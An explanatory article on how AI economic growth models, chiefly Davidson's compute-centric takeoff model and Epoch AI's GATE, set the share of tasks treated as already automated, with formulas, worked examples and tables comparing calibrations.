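# How much work has AI already automated? The starting share in AI growth models

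## What the starting share is and why models need one

Economists and AI researchers build growth models to project how artificial intelligence might change output, wages and the pace of research over the coming decades. Many of these models describe the economy as a collection of tasks that machines gradually take over from people as AI progresses. Such a simulation needs a starting share, which is the fraction of tasks it treats as already automated at its first date. Published values differ widely. Researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model begins close to zero, while *GATE* (2025), a model by the research organisation Epoch AI, begins at 10 percent.

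Some other starting values come from published statistics. Epoch AI takes the world's output (about 110 trillion dollars a year) and its labour force (3.6 billion people) more or less directly from the World Bank. No such statistic exists for the starting share. Epoch AI calls it a latent variable, meaning that nobody observes it directly and a modeller has to infer it from something else. The estimate depends heavily on what the modeller infers it from and on what counts as automated.

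### An economy made of tasks

The framework is older than current AI. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe automation as a process that has gone on for centuries. Farmers once threshed grain by hand, and a single combine harvester now does the work of dozens of people. Software and simple robots now do most of the tasks that elevator operators, typists and travel agents used to do.

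A task here is a type of work, such as reviewing contracts, and an instance is one performance of it, such as reviewing a particular contract. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Anthropic Institute, an arm of the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes the two because AI is adopted instance by instance. A law firm, for example, may review some contracts with AI and others without.

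Within a single task, people and machines replace each other freely. The amount of task *i* that gets done is the labour on it plus the capital on it, each multiplied by its own productivity at that task:

$$y_i = a_{L,i}\,\ell_i + a_{K,i}\,k_i$$

Firms assign a task to people or AI, whichever costs less. If a lawyer's review costs 200 dollars and an AI system's review of equal quality costs 150, a firm will use the AI system. A task is automated when AI becomes the cheaper option. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by computational complexity and represents automation as a rising threshold. Either capital or labour can do the tasks below the threshold, while only labour can do those above it.

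The tasks then combine into total output. The standard formula is a constant-elasticity-of-substitution aggregate, or CES, which Korinek, Jones and colleagues write as

$$Y = \left(\sum_i \omega_i^{1/\sigma}\; y_i^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

The formula raises the amount of each task to a power, multiplies it by the task's weight, adds up the results, and then undoes the power. The task weights ω (omega) add up to one and represent how important each task is. The elasticity of substitution σ (sigma) determines how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

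Korinek and colleagues set each weight equal to the task's share of spending in 2024, which they treat as the last year before large language models spread. Davidson's model weights tasks by their share of output in 2020, according to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. Fixing the base year matters because automation itself changes spending shares. When a machine makes a task cheaper and the elasticity is below one, people buy somewhat more of the task but spend less on it in total. At an elasticity of one half, a task whose unit cost falls to a quarter, with the general price level unchanged, ends up with half its former share of spending. Current weights would therefore shrink for the tasks that machines have taken over, and the measured share of automation could stall while automation continued.

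The elasticity determines how much a given amount of automation raises output. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5. At that value, if AI supplies an unlimited quantity of tasks that together carry a tenth of the weight, and the other tasks stay as they were, output rises by only 11 percent because the remaining tasks limit it. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. Epoch AI gives a milder example, in which the elasticity is two thirds and unlimited input to a third of all tasks multiplies the combined output of all tasks by 2.25. Epoch AI's default elasticity is about 0.6.

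Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), find that output jumps by a very large amount once firms can cheaply automate all but a small fraction of tasks, even with bottlenecks. By the same arithmetic, if a tenth of the weight is left to people and the elasticity is one half, output can rise to at most ten times its old level. The elasticity is uncertain. Korinek and colleagues note that published estimates fall on both sides of one, and a value above one would remove this limit. Epoch AI excludes such values because it wants its model to include bottlenecks.

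### What the number does in a simulation

One purpose of the starting share is to give AI some tasks to perform at the start of the simulation. Epoch AI divides tasks into those up to the current automated share, where people and "digital workers" (running copies of AI systems) both contribute, and those above it, where only people do. If the starting share is zero, the first group is empty. Chips that run AI systems then produce nothing at first, and the only reason to buy them is the expectation of future automation. Epoch AI says this parameter determines whether runtime compute, the computing power that runs AI systems after their training, has any economic value when the simulation begins.

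The starting share determines how much of first-year output the model attributes to computers and how much one more chip would add. It does not change the first-year total, because Epoch AI scales a general productivity term until the model matches measured output. The share also affects investment, since GATE's imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, chips, research on hardware and software, and ordinary capital according to what each will yield. With Epoch AI's default elasticity, unlimited digital workers on a tenth of tasks would raise the combined output of all tasks by about 18 percent if people stayed in their current tasks, and by about 31 percent if displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, as the model assumes by default. With a starting share of 1 percent, early chips would yield far less.

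The starting share also sets how far AI has already progressed, so a model needs a measure of that progress. Most use effective compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Developers use these operations to adjust the system's parameters, and researchers count them in FLOP (floating-point operations). Better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations, and studies that Epoch AI cites find that the raw computation needed for a given benchmark score halves every 9 to 16 months. In the summary of Davidson's report that the funder Coefficient Giving publishes, the effective compute of the largest training run is the product of software quality, operations per dollar and dollars spent.

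Modellers measure this progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If a developer spends ten times as much on chips that deliver twice the operations per dollar, and uses algorithms that are five times as efficient, effective compute rises a hundredfold, or by two orders of magnitude. Epoch AI acknowledges that this measure reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and leaves out the supply and quality of data, but argues that few other factors predict AI performance as well.

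An automation curve then ties effective compute to the share of tasks that AI can do. In GATE the curve is flat at the starting share until training runs reach a threshold, and from there it climbs in a straight line, with equal steps for each order of magnitude, until AI can do everything:

$$f = f_0 + (1 - f_0)\,\frac{x}{\Delta}$$

Here *f*₀ is the starting share, *x* is the number of orders of magnitude past the threshold, and Δ (delta) is the compute gap, the full distance from the threshold to complete automation. If the gap is five orders of magnitude, AI reaches 20 percent of tasks after one order of magnitude when the starting share is zero, and after 0.56 when it is 10 percent. The starting share therefore affects the estimated date of the 20 percent milestone, the point at which AI could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks by value. Davidson measures the length of takeoff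 from that point.

Both lines meet at 100 percent, so a higher starting share brings early milestones closer without reducing the effective compute that full automation requires. It can still bring the date of full automation forward, because more useful AI today attracts more investment in chips and research, which makes effective compute grow faster. Davidson's model has separate production functions for hardware research, software research, and goods and services, so it has to track the share of research that AI has automated as well as the share of the wider economy.

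### Four meanings of "already automated"

In the broadest sense, which Jones and Tonetti use, a task counts as automated if any machine performs it. Their list of tasks is fixed, and each task is work that people have always needed done, such as tilling the soil, whether with a hand tool, an ox and plough or a tractor with satellite guidance. The tractor counts as automation just as an AI system would.

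Under Davidson's test, AI can "readily automate" a task if using AI for it would be profitable and would take less than one year of engineering and reorganising work to set up. A task can meet this test even if nobody has automated it yet.

A third way to count is by usage. The affected share is the wage-weighted fraction of tasks on which people use AI, even if they still do most instances of each task without it. Korinek and colleagues take their figure from data that score a task as zero unless it has significant work-related use of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They multiply the affected share by the diffusion share, which is the fraction of an affected task's instances that people or firms do with AI. The product is the performed share, the fraction of all task instances done with AI. It includes instances in which AI only makes a worker faster, as well as those that AI completes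 outright. A stricter definition of "automated" would include only the latter and give a still smaller number.

A simple example shows how much the counts differ. Suppose people still do 100 equally weighted tasks. AI could readily take over 15 of them, so the share that AI could readily automate is 15 percent. People use AI on 10 of the tasks, so the affected share is 10 percent. They use it in one of every ten instances of each of those 10 tasks, so the performed share is 1 percent. Now suppose there are another 100 tasks, of the same weight, that older machines took over long ago. Those machines perform 100 of the 200 tasks, so the broadest count, which includes work done by any machine, is 50 percent, and AI's work could add at most half a percentage point.

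The order of these figures can vary. If people use AI as an assistant on many tasks that no AI system could take over as a whole, the affected share may exceed the share that AI could readily automate. But the performed share is a fraction of the affected share, so it can never be larger.

Using one kind of figure in a model that needs another can produce badly wrong results. The same toy economy can have a starting share of 1, 15 or 50 percent, depending on the kind of figure used. On the curve above, with its gap of five orders of magnitude, the 20 percent mark is almost a full order of magnitude away from a start of 1 percent, but only 0.3 orders of magnitude away from a start of 15 percent. At 50 percent, the economy has already passed it.

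Another difficulty is that the starting share has two uses, which need different definitions. Today's output depends on what AI actually does, which is the performed share, while the position on a curve of AI capability depends on what AI could do, which is closer to Davidson's test. A model that uses one number for both will misstate one of them whenever adoption lags behind capability. GATE reduces the problem by letting the supply of runtime compute limit how much of each automatable task AI does, but it has no separate term for firms that are slow to adopt. Korinek and colleagues' model has one, the diffusion share.

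### All tasks or cognitive tasks only

The starting share also depends on which tasks are in the denominator, and the models differ on this. Davidson's milestone refers to cognitive tasks, those a person could in principle do at a computer. Epoch AI uses all labour tasks, both cognitive and manual. Jones and Tonetti include tasks that people stopped doing generations ago.

If 60 of the 100 tasks that people still do in the toy economy are cognitive, and all of AI's tasks are among those 60, the counts are as follows.

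| What counts as "already automated" | Share of the 60 cognitive tasks | Share of the 100 tasks people still do | Share of all 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any machine performs the task | – | – | 50% |
| AI could readily take the task over | 25% | 15% | 7.5% |
| People use AI on the task | 16.7% | 10% | 5% |
| Task instances done with AI | 1.7% | 1% | 0.5% |

The same effect appears in real data on a smaller scale. Korinek and colleagues put the affected share at 22 percent in cognitive occupations and 1 percent in all others. Cognitive occupations employ 62.4 percent of American workers, so the share for the whole economy is 14 percent. The 22 and 14 percent figures are both correct, but a reader who sees them separately could easily mistake them for competing estimates.

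The same employment share gives a rough conversion between models. A fifth of cognitive tasks is about 12.5 percent of all the tasks that people do, assuming that cognitive work has the same share of wages as of employment and that American proportions hold for the world economy that Davidson models. The second assumption is shakier. Conversely, a starting share of 10 percent of all labour tasks would be 16 percent of cognitive tasks if all the automated tasks were cognitive.

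## Davidson's takeoff model: a start near zero

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimates the length of takeoff, which he defines as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He uses a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model, which calculates the starting share from other inputs. The user sets how much training compute AI needs to automate all cognitive tasks, and how much less it needs to automate 20 percent of them. The model then compares the largest training run at the start date with those two requirements. With Davidson's preferred values, the training runs of 2022 fall so far short that the starting share is practically zero.

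Davidson developed the model at Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch AI wrote the code, ran the simulations and set up a website where anyone can change the parameters.

### From investment to automation and back

In each step of the simulation, the automation curve converts the effective compute of the largest training run into a share of tasks. AI then does those tasks, both in the wider economy and in research on chips and algorithms. The resulting output and research determine how good chips and algorithms are in the next step and how much money goes into training.

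In Davidson's model, investment grows slowly until AI can readily automate 6 percent of tasks, a point he calls "wake up", and faster after that. Annual growth in the labour and capital used for hardware research then rises from about 4 percent to about 17 percent, and growth in the labour used for software research rises from 20 to 25 percent. After wake up, world spending on AI chips doubles roughly every three years, and the fraction of the world's chips used in the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap. Davidson estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has led to about five doublings in operations per dollar. The corresponding figure for software is about 1.25.

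Automation raises output in two ways. Workers move to the tasks that AI cannot do, and AI may do far more of the automated tasks than people ever did. In a simplified version without machinery, if AI takes over a share *x* of tasks, Davidson gives these limits for the factor by which output grows:

$$\frac{1}{1-x}\;\le\;\text{growth factor}\;\le\;\left(\frac{1}{1-x}\right)^{3}$$

The exponent of three comes from his guess about bottlenecks, an elasticity of substitution of two thirds. Automating 20 percent of tasks would multiply output by between 1.25 and 1.95. At 1 percent, the range is only 1.01 to 1.03, so in a simulation that starts below that level, AI accounts for almost none of the first-year output.

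The same arithmetic applies to research, where it matters more because faster research leads to larger training runs. In a rough calculation that ignores any help from AI, Davidson estimates that effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts eight years. The simulation includes more bottlenecks, which lengthens takeoff to about 12 years. Once AI contributes to research and output, takeoff shortens to about five years.

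Davidson's model can run with a share of zero because investment grows at fixed rates until wake-up, whether or not AI earns anything. In GATE, by contrast, a planner buys chips according to what they will yield. Davidson lists the fixed growth rates among his model's limitations and calls the investment assumptions "hacky". Because of these assumptions, the starting share also has little effect on the model until it approaches 6 percent.

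### The "readily" test

Davidson's test is whether using AI for a task would be profitable and take less than a year to set up, assuming organisations made the setup a priority. A task fails the test if AI could do it only after people had spent several years restructuring the work and preparing suitable inputs.

In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson distinguishes tasks AI can "readily perform" from tasks it can "readily automate". Performing a task requires a capable AI system. Automating it also requires enough chips to run enough copies to replace everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, for example, AI systems must be able to write more than a billion of similar quality. The compute gap is defined by what AI can readily perform, and the 20 percent milestone by what it can readily automate. In most simulations, AI can automate tasks soon after it can perform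 them, because chips for running AI are seldom the bottleneck. The delay can be longer if AI turns out to need little training compute, since the world may then have too few chips to run it widely.

The "perform" condition ignores the price of running the AI system. Davidson justifies this by arguing that computing was already cheap. He estimates that a chip performing 10¹⁴ operations per second rented for about a dollar an hour. A common estimate for the human brain is ten times as many operations per second, so matching it would cost about 10 dollars an hour. He concedes that the first AI system able to do a valuable task might still be very expensive to run. In that case, he writes, the date when automation becomes profitable would be more meaningful.

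Davidson counts as "cognitive" any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. The cognitive part of a plumber's work is taking in the sights and sounds of the problem, choosing a plan and deciding on each movement. He also defines tasks narrowly enough that AI either can or cannot do each one, so the model never counts a task as partly automated.

Each task's weight is the money people earned while doing it, as a fraction of all the money people earned:

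$$w_T=\frac{\sum_i \text{earnings of person } i \text{ from task } T}{\sum_i \text{earnings of person } i}$$

In the more precise definition, a task's weight is the percentage by which world output would rise if people did 1 percent more of that task. Davidson expects the two definitions to agree if the economy allocates its resources efficiently.

The full report and the summary both use 2020 as the base year, although Davidson has written 2022 elsewhere. The thresholds are also measured in compute using 2020 algorithms in the report, but 2022 algorithms in the *Monte Carlo analysis* on the model's website. Neither difference matters much. The distribution of earnings across tasks probably changed little in two years. Davidson assumes that software for training advanced AI doubles in quality every 2.5 years, so two years of progress is a factor of 1.7, or about a quarter of an order of magnitude.

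A larger problem is that the simulation leaves out physical labour. Davidson acknowledges in the *Takeoff speeds report* that a better model would have separate processes for AI taking over cognitive labour and robots taking over physical labour. His has only the first, so he values the 20 percent milestone at a fifth of all pay worldwide. World output was about 100 trillion dollars a year and workers received about half, so AI at the milestone could add roughly 10 trillion a year. Counting by occupation, as in the conversion above, a fifth of cognitive work is only about an eighth of all work. Davidson concedes that his figure is somewhat high because many tasks have a physical part, but adds that AI would probably produce more than the people it replaced.

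The model also has no delay between AI being able to do a task and firms using it, so the share of tasks AI can do equals the share it does. This assumption has little effect while both shares are near zero, but it makes the later output figures unreliable as forecasts of what firms will actually do.

### How compute sets the share

Davidson sets the top of the automation curve at 10³⁶ FLOP, his median estimate of the computation needed to train an AI system to do all cognitive tasks with 2020 algorithms. The figure is based on *Bio Anchors*, a report in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimates training requirements partly by analogy with brains and evolution. Her median for AI that would transform the economy was 10³⁵ FLOP, and Davidson multiplies this by ten because doing every cognitive task is harder.

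He then subtracts a compute gap of four orders of magnitude, which puts the requirement for 20 percent of tasks at 10³² FLOP. The evidence for the gap is thin, and Davidson considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. In one comparison, he notes that OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20 percent of tasks to all of them. That implies a gap of about five orders of magnitude.

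Data on brain size suggest a smaller gap. A brain 10 percent larger is associated with about five more IQ points. Davidson extrapolates that a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points, though he calls this extrapolation heroic. A model ten times as large might need 100 times the training compute, which gives a gap of two orders of magnitude.

If AI can learn the first fifth of tasks from exercises lasting seconds but needs exercises lasting months for the rest, the gap exceeds five orders of magnitude. The "readily" test is a reason to expect a smaller gap. Firms often have to redesign a job before AI can do part of it, and a task fails the test if the redesign takes too long. AI might therefore pass on few tasks until it can do nearly the whole job.

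Davidson explains the rule for the part of the curve below 20 percent in an appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report*. The distance from about 1 percent to 20 percent is half the distance from 20 to 100 percent. If the larger distance is four orders of magnitude, the smaller one is two, so AI begins to automate tasks at about 10³⁰ FLOP. The model's code fixes six points on the curve and connects them with straight lines on a logarithmic scale. With the default values, the points are as follows:

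| Share of cognitive tasks AI can readily perform | Training compute needed (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10³⁰ |
| 5% | 3.7 × 10³⁰ |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ |
| 20% | 10³² |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ |
| 100% | 10³⁶ |

The curve steepens as it rises. The first order of magnitude above 10³⁰ adds about 9 percentage points and the last adds about 22. Davidson thinks this shape is very likely because, in his view, recent increases in training compute seemed to unlock very few tasks.

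The largest training run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five and a half orders of magnitude below the point where the curve rises above zero. A hundredfold error in that figure would not change the starting share, which depends far more on the assumed requirement for full automation. Davidson also ran the model with a median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP for all tasks. With the same gap of four orders of magnitude, the curve would rise above zero at 10²⁵ FLOP, only half an order of magnitude above the largest run of 2022.

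Davidson adopted the half-distance rule partly for convenience. His best guess is that the lower stretch is at least as long as the upper one, but that assumption would have ruled out scenarios he wanted to explore. Suppose that AI needs 10³⁰ FLOP to do all tasks and the gap is four orders of magnitude. Equal stretches would put the 1 percent mark at 10²² FLOP. Developers had already far exceeded that level by 2022, so AI should have been able to do much more than 1 percent of tasks. Davidson thought AI revenues were too low for that to be true. The half-distance rule puts the mark at 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the largest training run of the time.

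With the default values, Davidson's own best guess would put the 1 percent mark at 10²⁸ FLOP instead of 10³⁰. The starting share in 2022 would still be zero, but AI would begin to automate tasks years earlier. Crossing two orders of magnitude takes four years at the pace in his rough calculation, and longer at the slower pace before wake-up. Wake-up would also come sooner. The model's dates for shares of 1, 5 or 10 percent are therefore much weaker evidence than its date for 20 percent, which itself depends on a very uncertain gap.

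The model uses observations of actual AI only to set limits. Davidson judged that the systems of 2022 were not close to 20 percent and that a 300-fold increase in effective compute, to about 10²⁷ FLOP, would not bring them to that level. He therefore wanted the 20 percent threshold above 10²⁷ FLOP, and probably above 10²⁸. When he runs the model thousands of times with randomly drawn parameters, he also redraws any set implying that AI can already readily automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of research and development. This filter reduces the median compute gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude because it removes draws that combine a wide gap with a low requirement for full automation, which would mean that AI was already doing a good deal of work. The filter accepts any starting share up to 1 percent, so the model provides no evidence about where in that range the true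 share lay.

### Why 20 percent, and when

Davidson describes the choice of 20 percent as fairly arbitrary. He thought 5 percent was too low, because AI could reach it through a few isolated successes such as automated driving. At 50 percent, AI might already be transforming the economy, so a measurement that started there would miss much of the takeoff. The 20 percent milestone marks the start of the period he wanted to measure. Investment changes abruptly in the model when AI reaches 6 percent, but nothing changes abruptly at 20 percent.

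Davidson's best-guess run reaches full automation in 2044 after a takeoff of about five years, so it passes the 20 percent milestone in about 2039. He also reports a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations, each with parameters drawn at random from his ranges. The published results differ somewhat.

| Version of the model | AI could readily automate 20% | AI could readily automate 100% | Length of takeoff |
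|---|---|---|---|
| Best-guess run | about 2039 | 2044 | about 5 years |
| Monte Carlo, medians | 2038 | 2043 | 2.9 years |
| Monte Carlo in the *Description*, medians | – | 2045 | 3.6 years |
| Monte Carlo with lower compute requirements, medians | – | 2033 | 1.7 years |

The medians in the second row come from the *Monte Carlo analysis*. The two dates are five years apart, although the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years, because each median is calculated separately and the takeoff figure excludes simulations in which full automation does not arrive before 2100. The median date of wake-up is 2036, less than two years before the 20 percent milestone.

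The median is not very informative by itself because the spread is so wide. A tenth of the simulations reach 20 percent before late 2027, and another tenth do not reach it until after early 2088. Most of the uncertainty about the arrival date comes from the range of training requirements that Davidson took from *Bio Anchors*.

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* has later medians than the summary. The reason is unclear, but the two evidently report different runs. The interactive version gives different dates again. One reader plotted it with the default settings and found that the automated share was negligible at first and reached 1 percent only around 2029. Others have read the defaults as 20 percent by about 2036 and full automation by about 2040. A setting that lets AI compensate for a smaller training run by running longer may explain part of the difference, since Davidson reports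 that it brings his best-guess date forward by about five years. A growth model that takes its date for 20 percent automation from Davidson could therefore use 2036, 2038 or 2039, depending on the version.

Neither Davidson nor Epoch AI appears to have published new default values for the model since 2023. An outside analyst has updated it using Epoch AI's later estimate that effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, up from about 2.5-fold in the original. The analyst also replaced the distant thresholds with an assumption about the present, that the AI systems of late 2024, with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, could already automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. Working forward from there, the analyst put the requirement for full automation at about 2 × 10³² FLOP, which the model reaches around 2030. On Davidson's default curve, systems with 10²⁷ FLOP could not readily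 automate any tasks.

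## Epoch AI's GATE model: a start at 10 percent

Epoch AI released GATE in March 2025, and its simulations begin in that year with 10 percent of tasks already automated. Epoch AI considers anything from 5 to 20 percent plausible. The starting share is an input in GATE, so Epoch AI needed evidence for a particular number, whereas in Davidson's model the share follows from other inputs and comes out near zero.

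Epoch AI defines the parameter loosely. It describes theAI share as roughly the fraction of tasks automated at the start, but its list of parameters gives it as the fraction that *can* be automated. Epoch AI takes no position on which tasks AI automates first, and all tasks have equal weight in production. The share has to be above zero so that running compute has some value at the start. Epoch AI bases its choice of 10 percent on how much the world spends on computing and on a study of how automation changed the American economy.

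### From spending on computing to a share of tasks

Epoch AI estimates that computing's share of world output rose from zero to about 0.1 percent by the 2000s. It enters that share into GATE's production function, along with its estimates of how much computation each task requires, and calculates that 10 percent of all tasks are automated.

This is possible because GATE's elasticity of substitution is below one, so spending on a task falls as computers make it cheaper. Let *p* be the cost of having a computer do a task, as a fraction of what a person would cost. If *f* is the share of tasks that computers do and σ is the elasticity, the automated tasks' share of all spending on tasks is

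$$s=\frac{f\,p^{\,1-\sigma}}{f\,p^{\,1-\sigma}+(1-f)}$$

By default, 65 percent of output in GATE goes to tasks and 35 percent to ordinary capital, so computing's share of output is 0.65 times *s*.

Suppose that computers do the automated tasks at one fifty-thousandth of the cost of people. With GATE's default elasticity of about 0.61, the economy then uses about 700 times as much of each automated task as of each task that people still do. Spending on each automated task is therefore about 1.4 percent of spending on each task that people do. If a tenth of tasks are automated, they account for about 0.16 percent of spending on tasks, or 0.1 percent of output.

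This example uses a cost ratio chosen to reproduce Epoch AI's result, but GATE's other values make that ratio plausible. Epoch AI bases its estimate of the computation needed for the easiest task on software that recognises printed characters. Reading 20 characters a second, at about a million operations each, takes roughly 10¹⁵ operations a year. The computation needed rises about eightfold over the easiest tenth of tasks. A dollar's worth of hardware in 2025 performs about 10¹⁸ operations a year, so a digital worker on any of these tasks needs less than a cent's worth of chips.

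Epoch AI assumes that chip performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. Twenty years earlier, the same digital worker would have needed between 26 cents' and two dollars' worth of chips. Average pay in GATE is about 20,000 dollars a year, and one fifty-thousandth of that is 40 cents.

### How much the result depends on the inputs

The elasticity makes an enormous difference. Epoch AI derived its default from published estimates for whole economies that run from 0.45 to 0.87. Keeping the cost ratio and the 0.1 percent of output fixed, the formula gives these starting shares:

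| Elasticity of substitution | Spending on an automated task, relative to one that people do | Starting share implied by 0.1% of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.26% | 37% |
| 0.61 (GATE's default) | 1.4% | 10% |
| 0.87 | 24% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.15% |

The estimates behind GATE's elasticity are consistent with a starting share from under 1 percent to over a third, so Epoch AI's range of 5 to 20 percent is much too narrow.

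It is also unclear which year's spending the 10 percent represents. Epoch AI cites computing's share of output by the 2000s in one place and today's share in another, while its current documentation refers to a different amount, the share of world output that now goes to running compute. Epoch AI estimates that investment in computing was about 200 billion dollars in 2024, or 0.18 percent of world output, and some of that paid for training.

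Calibrating GATE to current spending would probably raise the starting share from 10 percent to near the top of Epoch AI's range. GATE's defaults for 2025 include 10²⁸ operations a year for running AI systems. In a rough calculation with GATE's formulas, a starting share of 10 percent makes that computing worth only about 0.02 percent of output. The starting share would have to be about 17 percent for the computing to be worth 0.1 percent of output, and about 20 percent for it to be worth 0.18 percent. Computing has become so much cheaper since the 2000s that the same spending now implies more automated tasks.

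The older spending figure is uncertain too. Epoch AI notes that worldwide chip revenue was about 0.4 percent of output in 2005, four times the share it used. At the example's cost ratio, 0.4 percent would imply that computers had already automated about 30 percent of tasks.

At best, the calculation estimates how much work ordinary computing had taken over by the 2000s, not how much modern AI has automated. Computers at that time kept accounts, sorted records and read printed text, and large language models did not exist. Some of the spending also went to games and other uses that replaced nobody's work.

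This explains part of the difference from Davidson's model. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020, so a task that computers took over completely in 1990 has no weight, whereas in GATE it counts as much as any other. So 10 percent of GATE's tasks could be automated even if AI could not yet readily automate any of the tasks in Davidson's model.

### Thirty years of automation in the United States

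Epoch AI's other evidence comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), which studies how the economy divides tasks between capital and labour (the "task content of production"). Automation moves tasks from people to machines (the displacement effect), and new tasks for people shift the balance back towards labour (the reinstatement effect). Acemoglu and Restrepo infer the size of these changes from industry-level data. According to Epoch AI, they found a net change of about 10 percent between 1987 and 2017.

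A net change in task content differs from a starting share partly because it also counts new tasks for people. If machines took over 20 percent of tasks and new tasks for people made up for half of the loss, the net change would be 10 percent. GATE has a fixed list of tasks, so it has no equivalent of this reinstatement effect, and the gross figure, 20 percent in this example, would fit its definition of the starting share better.

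The 10 percent also measures a change over thirty years, while GATE's starting value is the total share of tasks already automated, so tasks that machines took over before 1987 are left out. The data cover one country, but GATE models the world. Acemoglu and Restrepo also find that displacement accelerated especially in manufacturing, where much of the automation came from industrial machinery. Because the period ends in 2017, language models contributed practically nothing to the automation measured.

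The two arguments lead to the same number, but this is weak confirmation. One is about the work of computers worldwide up to the 2000s, while the other is about the net effect of all kinds of machines on American labour in a later, overlapping period. If either figure had been 5 or 20 percent, Epoch AI could have defended it about as well.

### Why the share stays at 10 percent at first

The flat part of GATE's automation curve ends one compute gap below *T*, the effective training compute needed to automate all tasks.

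Epoch AI takes its value for *T*, 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, from *Bio Anchors*, the report that Davidson also used. The user sets the compute gap indirectly by choosing a compute gap fraction, which is the fraction of the distance from today's largest training run to full automation over which the share rises. The default is 0.55.

The largest training run at the start is 5 × 10²⁵ (about 10²⁵·⁷) FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra. This is 10.8 orders of magnitude below *T*. Multiplying that distance by 0.55 gives a compute gap of 5.9 orders of magnitude, so AI automates its first new task at about 10³⁰·⁶ FLOP. Until then, the share stays at exactly 10 percent while effective compute grows by 4.9 orders of magnitude, or about 70,000-fold. After that, each order of magnitude of effective compute adds about 15 percentage points to the share.

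The training run itself can grow by less than that, because an AI system can also do harder tasks if it runs for longer. Epoch AI allows up to five orders of magnitude of extra running compute per task and counts every two of them as one order of magnitude of training compute. The full five add 2.5 orders of magnitude, so a training run of about 10²⁸·¹ FLOP, about 230 times the size of the starting run, is enough for the first new task. Such tasks take a lot of running compute at first, and less as training runs grow.

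Epoch AI acknowledges that it has little evidence for the compute gap fraction. It cites forecasts that AI could automate a substantial amount of work within a decade. It estimates that a decade of growth at current rates would bring training runs to about 10³⁰·⁵ FLOP, and it starts the rise in automation there. But if AI can do a substantial amount of work by the end of the decade, it should have automated its first new tasks well before then. Epoch AI also cites research suggesting that existing systems can already automate some tasks that older ones could not. The curve is flat at the size of today's training runs, so it omits those tasks unless they are part of the original 10 percent.

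There are inconsistencies in the definition as well. Epoch AI describes the gap in words as the distance from the easiest task not yet automated to full automation, which agrees with the curve. Its formula for the fraction, in which *C* is effective training compute, instead measures from 20 percent automation, as Davidson does:

$$\text{compute gap fraction}=\frac{\log_{10}C_{100\%}-\log_{10}C_{20\%}}{\log_{10}C_{100\%}-\log_{10}C_{\text{start}}}$$

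Epoch AI originally published two values for the default, 0.55 and 0.52. The effect of these differences is modest compared with that of the range Epoch AI allows, from 0.4 to 0.8:

| Compute gap fraction | First new task (FLOP) | 20% of tasks (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55, measured from the easiest remaining task | 10³⁰·⁶ | 10³¹·² |
| 0.55, measured from 20% automation | 10²⁹·⁸ | 10³⁰·⁶ |
| 0.52, measured from the easiest remaining task | 10³⁰·⁹ | 10³¹·⁵ |
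| 0.4, measured from the easiest remaining task | 10³²·² | 10³²·⁷ |
| 0.8, measured from the easiest remaining task | 10²⁷·⁹ | 10²⁸·⁸ |

All of these figures include the adjustment for running compute. With a fraction of 0.8, the starting run is already close to the threshold. It counts as about 10²⁸·² FLOP after the adjustment, so AI has automated slightly more than 10 percent of tasks from the first day.

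GATE's planner starts building chips at once, before the automated share rises, because it foresees that AI will eventually do everything. In announcing *GATE*, Epoch AI reported that with the default settings the model immediately assigns 20 percent of world output to AI development, and called this unrealistic. That is about a hundred times actual investment in computing in 2024. Epoch AI infers the starting share from observed spending, but simulated spending far exceeds that level from the first step.

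### Reviews and later changes

Epoch AI published two outside reviews of GATE. Both criticise assumptions that affect the 10 percent start or the curve that follows, though neither discusses the start directly.

The economist Ben Golub, in the more favourable of the reviews on Epoch AI's website, objects that the model uses a single constant to represent how people and AI complement each other. He expects this relationship to change as AI improves and suspects that many of the model's qualitative predictions would change with it. That constant determines the elasticity, which can move the inferred starting share from under 1 percent to over a third. Golub also asks for a clearer account of how the cost of running AI depends on model size. Running costs are the other main input when Epoch AI converts spending into tasks.

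AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks GATE is too conservative. He ran the preset scenario for the 95th percentile and found it much less aggressive than his own median expectation. He argues that GATE in effect ignores AI that is faster or better than people, and he could not see how it represents AI speeding up research. In GATE, research on chips and algorithms depends on funding, and there is no separate variable for the share of that research AI has automated. GATE therefore has only one starting share, for the whole economy, whereas Davidson's model also tracks automation in research.

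Epoch AI's current documentation no longer lists the starting share in its parameter tables, but an FAQ answer still gives it as approximately 10 percent. Epoch AI bases the figure there only on spending and does not mention Acemoglu and Restrepo. The compute gap fraction is now 55 percent throughout, but the formula still refers to 20 percent automation.

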